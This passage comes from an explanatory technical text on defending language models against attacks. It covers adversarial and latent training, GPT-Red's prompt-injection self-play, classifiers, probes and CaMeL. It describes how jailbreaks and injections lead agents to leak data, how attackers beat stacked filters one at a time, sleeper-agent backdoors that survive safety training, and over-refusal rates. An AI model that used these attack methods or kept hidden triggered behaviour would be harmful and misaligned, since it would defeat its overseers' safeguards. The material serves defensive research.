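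The robustness covers only attacks like those in the search. When the attacker took 20 steps instead of the seven used in training, accuracy on the photos fell from 50.0 to 45.8 percent. Accuracy on the digits dropped sharply once the changes became slightly larger than in training. Training against a weak search can give almost no protection. A network trained with a single-step attack and a large limit on the changes (ε) learned to handle the few kinds of altered image that this attack produces, but had no robustness to a multi-step attack.

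### Giving more weight to the tail

A developer can also train directly on conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst share α of cases. One standard way to write the objective is

$$\min_{\theta,\,t}\ \ t+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-t,\,0)\big]$$

At the optimum, t is the loss at which the tail begins, and examples with a lower loss don't affect the update. With α at 1 percent and a batch of 1,000 examples, about ten examples determine each update, so training is noisy. Mislabelled examples are also likely to fall in the tail, because a model that predicts their correct label receives a high loss.

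If the developer knows which kinds of input matter, they can minimise the loss on the worst group instead. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied this objective, called group distributionally robust optimisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Here P<sub>g</sub> is the distribution of inputs in group g. In one of the paper's datasets, a network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appeared against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A network that judges by the background does well on average but badly on waterbirds on land.

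Changing the objective alone helped surprisingly little. A large network can memorise all 56 images, so its training loss on them is close to zero. When the loss on every group is close to zero, so is the maximum, and the new objective barely changes the network. The network still relies on the background, but the resulting errors appear only on new images.

Sagawa and colleagues solved this with stronger regularisation, either penalising large parameters heavily or stopping training early. The network could then no longer fit its training data perfectly, and the objective determined which errors it made. The table gives accuracy on new examples from the worst group.

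| Dataset | Average loss, full training | Worst-group loss, full training | Average loss, stopped early | Worst-group loss, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour in celebrity photos | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With the averaged objective, early stopping lowered accuracy on the rare group in two datasets, since the network stopped fitting those examples first. With the worst-group objective, early stopping raised the rare group's accuracy in all three datasets but lowered average accuracy by up to about 3 points.

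In the experiment on the last dataset in the table, which used the early language model BERT, stopping early helped but a stronger penalty on the parameters did not, so the right kind of regularisation depends on the model. Recent work has applied tail objectives to generative models, though the objective that Liu, Wu and colleagues start from still averages over prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum's training for forecastable risk also concentrates on the highest-risk inputs. All these methods can only reweight examples already in the data. A group objective also requires someone to name the groups beforehand, and an attacker has no reason to stay within them.

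### Redwood's attempt to eliminate injuries

Redwood Research combined adversarial training with a very strict filter in an experiment with a story generator. The generator received three sentences of a story and had to write a fourth in which nobody got hurt. A second, smaller model, the classifier, scored each sentence for injury, and the system rejected any sentence that scored above a threshold and tried again. A failure was a sentence that described an injury but passed the classifier.

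Ziegler and colleagues first trained the classifier on ordinary story excerpts and then attacked it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier missed. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased these passages. In the third, contractors rewrote further examples with a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far, keeping the total number of examples the same.

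They also set the threshold as low as they could without human raters judging the stories noticeably worse. The final thresholds were around 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the system rejected sentences with even a slight sign of injury. It also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but in this task the generator could write another one.

The final classifier missed two injuries in a test on 100,033 new excerpts, 2,447 of which contained an injury. The original classifier, which was trained without attacks, also missed two. Most of the reliability on ordinary inputs therefore came from the strict threshold rather than adversarial training. The test was also too small to detect a modest improvement, since two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.26 percent.

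Contractors using the tool needed 13 minutes on average to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 to 44 minutes. This is a clear improvement, but at 26 minutes per failure, one person could still find about 18 in an eight-hour day.

The remaining failures seemed milder. The original classifier had accepted a sentence revealing that a character had only one hand left. One of the final classifier's worst misses only implied that someone's father had died earlier. But a single researcher rated just ten examples per classifier, and the research team could still write examples that got past the classifier with more direct injuries than those in the contractors' examples. The classifier had 304 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and Ziegler and colleagues expected a larger one to do substantially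 better without eliminating the problem.

### Attacking the model's internal activations

For text, the inner search is slow and may never find the input that causes a particular failure. Latent adversarial training avoids both problems by changing the model's internal activations instead of its input. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a model into an early part f, which turns the input into activations, and a later part g, which turns these into an output:

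$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Latent adversarial training differs from ordinary adversarial training only in that it perturbs the model's internal activations instead of its input. Suppose a model misbehaves when its input contains a secret password. Developers can't train on the password without knowing it, but the password has to cause the misbehaviour through some pattern of activations. A search over perturbations might find that pattern, or a similar one, while the model processes a harmless sentence. The search may also find patterns that no real input could produce, in which case the model is trained to resist activations that would never occur in use.

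Casper and colleagues tested latent training against attacks they hadn't used in training. For an image classifier facing 18 such attacks, it improved the trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy by 68 percent more than training against attacks on the input did. For a text classifier trained on Redwood's injury data, the advantage was only about 1 percent. The results also depended heavily on which layer they attacked, and the permitted size of δ has no obvious meaning to help developers choose it.

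In that work, the search was for any change that raised the loss. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead searched for changes that made the model give a specific harmful answer, then trained it to refuse despite them (*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*). The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B. The last column adds attacks on the model's activations and on its numerical representation of the input words.

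| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with internal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Another AI model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Gradient search for a suffix | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Long prompt with many examples | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

Ordinary refusal training stopped every direct request but left the model slightly more vulnerable to rewritten ones. Adding internal attacks to the training made the model more resistant to rewritten requests than the original model was. The model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 63.8 to 61.3 percent. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the automatic grader wrongly counted many attacks as successes, so the true success rates may be lower, but they could still jailbreak the model by hand.

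Internal attacks also take little compute. On Llama 2 7B, the method needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model than a defence that searches for attacks in text, and did as well or better on all but one measure. But Sheshadri and colleagues found training hard to stabilise, and all their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

### GPT-Red and self-play

OpenAI took the more resource-intensive approach of training an attacker that writes real inputs. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attacker and a group of defending models learned by competing with each other. In each round, the training program picks a task, such as answering a question from a user's emails, and a place where an outsider could have planted text. GPT-Red sees part of the task, writes an injection, tries it on the defender and revises it. It then submits a final version,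 which the program inserts into a fresh run of the task.

GPT-Red gets a reward if the defender follows the injected instructions, for example by leaking simulated private data. GPT-Red gets no reward if it breaks the rules of the threat model, which usually allow it to change only one tool result or a few unimportant files. The defender gets a reward for ignoring the injection and finishing the user's task. If it didn't have to finish the task, it could earn the full reward by refusing to read emails.

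As the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red has to find another. In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues compared a learning attacker with attackers that didn't learn. Defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and resisted new direct injections best. The attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks when it faced only one defender, but a varied group forced it to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

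This may avoid the problem that Tseng and colleagues suspect in KataGo's self-play. A copy of KataGo tries to play good Go, whereas GPT-Red's only aim is to make its opponent fail. But GPT-Red can also miss attacks, and the defenders won't learn to resist the ones it misses.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red from a copy of GPT-5.5, using about as much compute as it spends on reinforcement learning for a production model. In a recreation of a public competition, GPT-Red found successful injections against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human participants. Part of this advantage comes from practising on the defender. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without practice, and much better with practice. GPT-Red also got a real vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

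OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed six times less often on the company's hardest direct-injection test than its best model from four months earlier. Other results vary widely with the choice of attacks:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeed |
| GPT-Red's injections in the recreated competition | Under 4% succeed |
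| Injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | Under 10% succeed, compared with over 95% against GPT-5.1 |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and kinds of task left out of training | The model resists between about 50% and 89% |

For the last row, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also left some datasets and all coding-agent tasks out of training. Grading errors account for some of the apparent failures, but an attack success rate of 0.05 percent still doesn't carry over to harder attacks or unfamiliar tasks.

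As described earlier, attackers outside OpenAI still got past Sol's defences, using prompt injections collected by Gray Swan and universal jailbreaks from AISI. The jailbreaks are consistent with OpenAI's results, because the GPT-Red attacks used to train GPT-5.6 were prompt injections. But they show that training against one kind of attack may help little against another.

### Who gains more from extra compute

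Making models larger does not reliably make them robust, so much of this work is still needed. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested models from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as detecting spam. Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. An attack on a classifier of film reviews succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20 percent of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On the spam task, however, a model over 50 times larger than another was easier to attack.

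Adversarial training worked at every model size. In several tasks, five rounds cut the attacks' success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach the same robustness, but they used more compute overall because each example takes more compute to process.

Howe and colleagues then measured how much compute an attacker needs to keep a 2 percent success rate as the defender trains longer. The results roughly follow

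$$A\propto D^{\,s}$$

where A is the attacker's compute per input, D is the defender's training compute, and s was below 1 for every model size. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only 10 times as much. For a model of fixed size, attackers therefore gain more when both sides increase their spending at the same rate.

Attacks may still take a lot of compute. The defender trains the model once, while Howe and colleagues' attacker has to search again for each input unless it finds a reusable attack. Larger models also shifted the whole curve in the defender's favour. If that trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it. The evidence comes mainly from classifiers, and the attacks added a short string to the text, so these tests differ greatly from attacks on a chatbot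 with many layers of defence.

Robustness depended heavily on the position of that string. Howe and colleagues trained models against strings at the end of a text. Larger models kept most of their robustness when the string moved to a point 90 percent of the way through, but no model did when it moved to the beginning, although a person would hardly regard this as a new kind of attack.

Training against one kind of attack can make others more effective. Casper and colleagues trained image classifiers to resist small pixel changes, and most of them became more vulnerable to other attacks.

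### Proving that small changes can't matter

Certification replaces the search for attacks with a proof. A method called randomised smoothing can do this for classifiers of any size. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed it as a provable defence, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) later proved a stronger guarantee for it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. To classify an image, the program makes many copies, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value in each copy, and runs the original classifier on them. The smoothed classifier outputs the most common label.

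Let p<sub>A</sub> be the probability of the most common label on a noisy copy and p<sub>B</sub> the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that no change to the image shorter than R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the normal quantile, as before. If all the other labels together have probability 1 − p<sub>A</sub>, this simplifies to

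$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

For σ = 0.5 and p<sub>A</sub> = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. If each colour value runs from 0 to 1, an attacker could stay within this radius by changing one value from 0 to 1, or 1,000 values by about 0.037 each.

The proof considers the original classifier that would be easiest to attack given p<sub>A</sub>. This turns out to have a flat boundary at distance σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>) from the image. A change of length d straight towards the boundary lowers the probability of the most common label to

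$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-d/\sigma\big)$$

and this stays above one half as long as d is less than R. Ford and colleagues' limit on the distance to the nearest error contains the same expression. There, it describes how close errors must be to a noisy image for any classifier. Here, it describes how far away they must be once the classifier decides by majority vote.

On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifier at each radius gave a correct and certified answer for 49 percent of images at radius 0.5, 37 percent at radius 1 and 12 percent at radius 3. Larger radii require more noise, which lowered ordinary accuracy from 67 percent for the classifier that did best at radius 0.5 to 44 percent for the one that did best at radius 3.

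Nobody can calculate p<sub>A</sub> exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image. They allowed a 0.1 percent chance that a certificate was wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, this method can't certify a radius above about 3.8σ. Predicting a label without certifying it required far fewer copies and took 0.15 seconds.

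Cohen and colleagues also proved that the certified set can't be any larger without further knowledge of the classifier. This set is a ball around the image, so a rotated or cropped picture can easily fall outside it. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), researchers have since found versions of smoothing that certify other shapes, but also negative results about what it can achieve.

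Free text presents further difficulties. Words have no natural equivalent of slightly more brightness, and adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. A developer could instead certify a text classifier against a limited number of edits, such as replacing any three words. In a 100-word prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, that gives

$$\binom{100}{3}\times 50{,}000^3\approx 2\times10^{19}$$

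combinations, too many to test one by one, so a proof would be valuable. But it wouldn't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole prompt, which is what most jailbreakers do. Smoothing also depends on a vote among a fixed set of labels. A chatbot can phrase the same answer in countless ways, so a developer would first need a classifier to decide which answers count as the same, and that classifier can make mistakes too.

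### Refusing too much

The easiest way for a model to resist attacks is to refuse anything that resembles one. Sheshadri and colleagues tested for this by giving Llama 2 7B harmless requests worded like harmful ones. The original model refused 2.4 percent of them. A version adversarially trained with a search for text attacks refused 6.2 percent, and a version trained with internal attacks refused 3.8 percent.

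Whether such a rate is acceptable depends on the product. Redwood could accept a classifier that rejected a quarter of harmless sentences because the generator could easily write another, but a nurse whose question about a dangerous drug interaction is refused has no such alternative. A developer comparing two defences should first adjust them to the same rate of false refusals, or the stricter one will appear more robust simply because it refuses more.

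OpenAI reports that training with GPT-Red left GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities intact and that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests. This is plausible, since the defender had to finish its task to earn a reward, but the evidence comes from OpenAI's own tests.

### Hidden triggers that survive training

The least reassuring results concern failures that depend on a hidden trigger. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well until a trigger appeared, such as any sign that the year was 2024. The hidden behaviour survived further training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer in tests but kept the hidden behaviour.

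The training objective helps explain why adversarial training can fail to remove a triggered behavior. If the search never finds the trigger, the model already behaves well on every training example, so there is nothing to correct. If the search finds inputs that merely resemble the trigger, the model can lower its loss by learning to distinguish them from the real one.

Latent adversarial training seems a natural remedy because it doesn't require knowing the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues tried it on five models in which other researchers had planted triggers for harmful answers. They scored the answers with a reward model that gives safer answers higher scores. For one trigger, the score was −12.9 before treatment, −8.7 after ordinary training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 2.7 when they added attacks on the model's internal activations. Adding these attacks helped with all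 five triggers, while ordinary training alone made one of them stronger. They suggest that their method solves the problem Hubinger and colleagues raised.

That conclusion goes too far, because they knew what kind of bad behaviour to look for, even though they didn't know the triggers. A developer may know neither. Casper and colleagues, whose method didn't target a specific behaviour, got mixed results. With one dataset, latent training removed planted triggers from a language model better than training against attacks on the input did, but with another it did worse. Some settings of both methods strengthened the triggers. Neither group tested the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed.

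Training may also suppress a behaviour without removing the ability behind it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model to suppress hazardous knowledge about biology and hacking, then retrained it repeatedly on two examples of the suppressed material. This restored, on average, about 75 percent of the lost performance when the original training used standard methods, and about 60 percent when it included internal attacks. Anyone who can retrain a published model could therefore undo much of the protection.

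### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on who supplies the inputs. If the developer is mainly concerned about chance failures and the system can discard a bad output and try again, a strict threshold takes little effort and may achieve most of what the developer needs, as it did for Redwood. If the developer can name the rare groups that matter and has labelled examples of them, training on the worst group is a good option, as long as the model doesn't just memorise those examples.

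Adversarial training has the best record so far against attackers who write their own text. An attacker that keeps learning produces better training data than a fixed list of old attacks, but only a few companies can afford to run one on OpenAI's scale. For a small open model and a known kind of harmful answer, internal attacks are much cheaper and worth trying first. Randomised smoothing suits a narrower case, such as a sensor or image classifier whose attackers can make only small changes. Before using it, a developer should check that those attackers couldn't rotate the image or cover part of it.

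Developers can also combine these methods, for example by adding internal attacks to refusal training, or by training a classifier on the worst group and then setting a strict threshold. To test a combination, the developer should keep some attacks and whole types of task out of training, as OpenAI did with coding agents, and then give the finished model to attackers who had no part in training it.

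## Filters, restricted permissions and repairs around the model

Training leaves some failures in a model, and testing will not find all of them, so developers also add protection around the model. Filters can stop a dangerous request or answer, and ordinary software can limit what a misled agent can do. If an attack still gets through, the developer may notice it and repair the system before many people use the attack.

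### Classifiers trained from written rules

A safeguard classifier is a separate model that reads inputs, outputs or internal activations and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains such models. Staff write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The one for chemical weapons, for example, permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers for each category. Other programs translate these, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains the classifiers on the results and a large pool of harmless text.

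Anthropic addresses the coverage problem by generating examples of dangerous requests, which are too rare in ordinary traffic to learn from. When a new danger appears, staff can add a rule and generate more examples.

The 2025 system had two classifiers. One checked the user's input, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it. After every token, the second classifier estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful, so it could stop the answer partway through.

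Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype of a guarded model by finding one technique that would extract answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on this and submitted 113 reports. None of their techniques got all ten answers in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product.

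A later version used smaller classifiers and a much longer list of permitted content. In an automated test, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. It refused an extra 0.38 percent of real traffic and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model.

However, a fixed set of machine-written attacks is a weaker test than thousands of hours of human effort. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same work, reports on a week-long public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. In the first five days, none of the 339 participants got the model to answer all eight. Four did so in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had an advantage over real attackers because an automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough.

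### Reading the model's activations

If one classifier reads only the request and another reads only the answer, they can miss attacks in which neither looks dangerous by itself. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found such attacks in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and switched to a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. It used about 50 percent more compute than the old pair.

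To save money, they first had a small classifier screen everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and passed on about 10 percent of traffic. As a share of the cost of running the large classifier on everything, the total was

$$\tfrac{1}{3}+0.10\approx 0.43$$

and the small classifier accounted for 77 percent of it. The best way to save more was to replace the small classifier with something cheaper.

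Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, which reuses the activations that the guarded model computes anyway. At each token t, the probe multiplies the activations a<sub>t</sub> by learned weights w, adds a constant b, and converts the result into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

$$p_t=\sigma(w\cdot a_t+b)$$

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For a mid-sized open model, the probe takes an estimated 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Almost all the compute therefore goes to the 5.5 percent of traffic that the probe passes on. This cuts compute about eightfold, from 0.43 to about 0.055.

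The probe scores each token, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful answer and a harmless one may open with the same innocuous sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe towards 50 percent on that shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give each token a weight that grows exponentially with its score. A low score at the start of a harmful answer then adds almost nothing to the training loss, while a high score anywhere in a harmless answer adds a lot. They also average the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer.

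The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Relative compute cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
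| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is beyond doubt, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with a 12 percent chance of one or none. The systems also guarded different models, and some of the questions and prizes changed between tests.

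No participant found a universal jailbreak for the version with the probe in about 1,700 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak that got fully detailed answers from the version with two classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Other developers and products now use the same idea. According to SC Media, Claude Fable 5 has a probe on its internal activations and a classifier that makes the final decision. OpenAI added activation classifiers to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. When a classifier fires, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue.

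### Where to set the threshold

A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses how high the score must be before the system blocks a request. Nearly all requests are harmless, so even a low false-positive rate causes many mistakes. A classifier that wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of harmless requests will block

$$0.005\times 1{,}000{,}000{,}000=5{,}000{,}000$$

of every billion. Suppose there are also 1,000 harmful requests, and the classifier catches 950 of them. Then only about one blocked request in 5,300 is harmful, and someone who reviewed the blocked requests one at a time would almost always be looking at an innocent user. At a false-positive rate of 0.05 percent, it would be one in about 530.

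It can still be right to block them. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, h the harm done by answering a harmful request and c the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is better if

$$p\,h>(1-p)\,c,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad p>\frac{c}{c+h}$$

If h is 10,000 times c, the developer should block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Most of the blocked requests will be harmless, even if the classifier estimates p perfectly.

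Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because many of them unlock only a little more than the classifier would normally allow, and with a wide margin that extra material is still fairly harmless. Anthropic says the bypass that led to Fable 5's withdrawal was of this kind. Even a wide margin does not protect against a universal jailbreak.

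A false positive is less annoying if the user still gets an answer. When Fable 5's classifiers fire, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic and narrower safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier. In August, this cut the number of biology queries sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional drug developers can't use Fable 5 for much of their work.

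Some reductions in false positives come from changing the rules. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60 percent fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because users may now ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. The looser policy permits some requests that previously counted as false positives, so the figure doesn't measure how much better the classifier has become at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

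### Two filters against one attacker

Suppose two filters each miss 5 percent of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss

$$0.05\times0.05=0.0025$$

or 0.25 percent. But filters trained on similar data tend to find the same attacks difficult. If 4 percent of attacks fool both filters and each filter also misses another 1 percent at random, each still misses 5 percent alone, but together they miss about 4 percent. The second filter then stops only a fifth of the attacks that get past the first.

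OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 seem to show this effect. On biology examples chosen to be difficult, its monitoring system caught 87.7 percent from the prompt, 89.7 percent from the model's answer, and 94.8 percent overall. If the two checks made mistakes independently, both would miss 1.3 percent of the examples, but the overall figure implies that both missed 5.2 percent. For cybersecurity, both would miss about 5 percent if their mistakes were independent, and they actually missed 19.4 percent. These comparisons assume that the overall figure counts an example as caught if either check flags it. The two checks use the same kind of monitor, so it isn't surprising that they miss many of the same examples.

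Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less than those of two separate classifiers, although all of them learned from similar data. Averaging the scores of the probe and a classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging those of two classifiers. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make their mistakes less correlated.

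Attackers can still get past two filters whose errors are fully independent, because independence describes a fixed population of attacks and an attacker can choose which attacks to send. If each attempt has a 0.25 percent chance of success, someone who tries 1,000 different attacks has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and the first success takes 400 attempts on average. An attacker who can also tell which filter blocked an attempt may need far fewer. They can work on one filter until they beat it, which takes about 20 attempts, and then keep what worked while they spend another 20 on the other filter. That makes about 40 attempts in total, provided that beating the second filter doesn't undo the success against the first. Developers therefore have a good reason not to reveal which filter blocked a request.

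OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 go beyond text filters. The company trains the model to refuse, and the activation classifiers can interrupt an answer. Another fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity and passes them to a reasoning model, which compares them with a detailed policy. Automated systems also look for suspicious patterns across conversations. People whose work needs the most sensitive abilities have to verify their identity, which a prompt can't do for them, even though it may fool several text classifiers at once.

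OpenAI also relies on the length of a real cyberattack, which takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attacker needs a new jailbreak for each of 50 steps and each jailbreak works 90 percent of the time, the chance of completing all 50 without a block is about 0.5 percent. With a universal jailbreak that works on 99.9 percent of steps, the chance is about 95 percent. This is why OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks and worries less about those that work for a single task.

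Some attacks on filters also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two that cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent in one case and 49 percent in the other. But developers can't count on this. With blocking switched off, the best jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a hacking test only from 83.6 to 83.0 percent.

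With Astra, OpenAI put more work into the model's own refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of the requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Stronger refusals help most when the filters fail, as long as the same attack doesn't defeat both.

### Limiting what a misled agent can do

A developer can accept that some prompt injection attacks will fool a model, and restrict what the model can do when they succeed. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, does this by separating trusted instructions from untrusted data.

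Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague. A planning model reads only this request and writes a short program to find the notes, summarise them and send the summary to the colleague. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary. Ordinary software runs the program. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, this software labels every value with where it came from and who may read it, and a policy uses the labels to allow or deny each tool call.

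If the notes contain a hidden instruction to forward all the user's mail, the quarantined model may write a strange summary. But the program has no step that forwards mail, and the planning model never reads the notes, so the instruction can't make it add one. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches run, but can't create new ones. No filter can offer this guarantee, which holds however persuasive the injection is.

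An ordinary sandbox restricts an agent less precisely than CaMeL does. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email, where a misled agent can still send out private data in a plausible message. CaMeL can allow an email to one recipient and block the same email to another.

The guarantee holds only if the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, the software that runs the program works correctly, and someone has written sensible policies. If the user pastes a stranger's text into the request, the planning model will read it.

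The assumption about trusted requests can also fail when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database and another sent messages, each protected by CaMeL. The coordinating agent included text from the database in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. As a result, an injection in the database caused the messaging agent to send an extra email to an outsider. Across their tests, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2 percent succeeded with it on each agent. When they passed untrusted data between agents through a separate channel, no attack succeeded.

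CaMeL is also weaker against false data than against planted instructions. For example, an attacker might change the account number on an invoice without changing the agent's plan. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that attacks using false data succeeded 49.1 percent of the time against an undefended agent and 23.1 percent of the time with CaMeL. Planted instructions succeeded only 0.2 percent of the time even without a defence, because the underlying model already resisted them. As models get better at ignoring planted instructions, false data may become the larger problem.

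Strict policies can stop many of these attacks, but they also block useful work. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminates nearly all injections in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks, with comparable task performance. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which compares CaMeL with a rival design, reports that CaMeL blocked every attack with its policies on but completed far fewer tasks. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. Developers who read that CaMeL is both secure and useful should check that both results come from the same settings.

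Some tasks, such as "Read this file and follow its instructions", don't fit the design because the steps the agent must take depend on the contents of the untrusted material. In two trials in *The LLMbda Calculus*, the planning model got around the restriction by writing a program that would carry out any instructions it found in the file. This completed the user's task but again exposed the agent to an attacker's instructions.

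Agents that operate a computer through its screen face a similar difficulty, since they normally look at the screen before every click. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planning model write out all the likely situations in advance. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The protected agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still use a fake button to send an agent down a branch that the plan allowed but the user didn't want.

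CaMeL therefore suits an agent with predictable tasks and dangerous tools, such as one that pays invoices from a fixed list of suppliers. For an agent that has to browse freely, the user can reduce the damage in simpler ways. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) recommends that users of the agent in the company's Atlas browser stay logged out of websites where possible and give narrow instructions. The agent also asks for confirmation before making a purchase or sending an email, but this helps only if the user reads the request carefully.

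### Finding and repairing failures after release

Monitoring can reveal attacks that the filters miss, and it can also limit how many attempts an attacker gets. Suppose each attempt succeeds 0.25 percent of the time, and each failure carries a 5 percent risk that the developer bans the account. The chance of success before a ban is

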